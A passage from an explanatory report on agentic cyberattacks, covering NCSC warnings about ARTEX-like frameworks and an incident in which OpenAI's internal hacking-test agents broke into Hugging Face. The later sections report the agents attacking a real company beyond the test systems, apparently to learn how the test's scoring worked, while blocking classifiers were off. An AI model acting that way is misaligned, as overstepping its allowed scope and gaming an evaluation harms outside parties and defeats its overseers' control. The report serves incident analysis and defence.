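Most of the targets' problems were very basic, such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The framework that Google had described eight days earlier had to work out an attack from a newly published security fix, which the attackers in the British cases often didn't have to do.

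The NCSC's warning is valuable because the agency hears from victims. A developer of commercial models might see no sign of an attack that used an open-weight model, but the victim could still report it. The NCSC's account also matches Anthropic's and Google's that agents mainly make familiar attacks faster and cheaper. Because the NCSC has no AI model to sell, its account supports theirs better than the developers can support each other.

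But the size of the increase in AI-driven attacks in the UK is unclear. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reported a significant rise since September, while UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks* reported several incidents in the same period. Neither gave a number. An increase is plausible because free frameworks such as ARTEX were spreading at the time, but more victims may also have recognised and reported such attacks once they had heard of them.

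Infosecurity Magazine also reported that the security firm Infrawatch had found these frameworks running on 8,105 computers. Legitimate testers use the same software, so this figure is not a count of attackers.

The NCSC advised organisations under attack to find out which of their systems are open to the internet, close or protect as many as they can, and limit how many requests an account can make. It also recommended decoys that no legitimate user would touch, which can give early warning of an intruder and waste an agent's time. These measures work the same way whether the attacker uses Claude, a stolen key or a model on a private server.

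### When there is no malicious customer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. No threat actor was behind the break-in. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), nobody appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

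The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, saying that an autonomous agent had carried it out from start to finish. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, on 20 July, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and announced this the next day.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents had broken in to get the answers to the test. METR investigated and concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring worked. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

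Monitoring customers' accounts would not have solved this problem, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. A classifier that looks for hacking would not have helped much either, because hacking was the purpose of the test. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block it. If they had been on, they would presumably have blocked the authorised exercises as well.

The developer instead needed to notice that the agents were attacking a real company rather than the test systems. To do that, it has to monitor where the agents connect and be able to stop them immediately. Whitehouse made a similar point in a statement the NCSC issued after several incidents with AI models: "Relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough."

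OpenAI was also in a different position from a developer reporting on a criminal, because it was investigating its own test and explaining its own mistakes. It did so voluntarily, and according to Arnold and Llerena, the state laws on incident reporting arguably did not require it to tell anyone.
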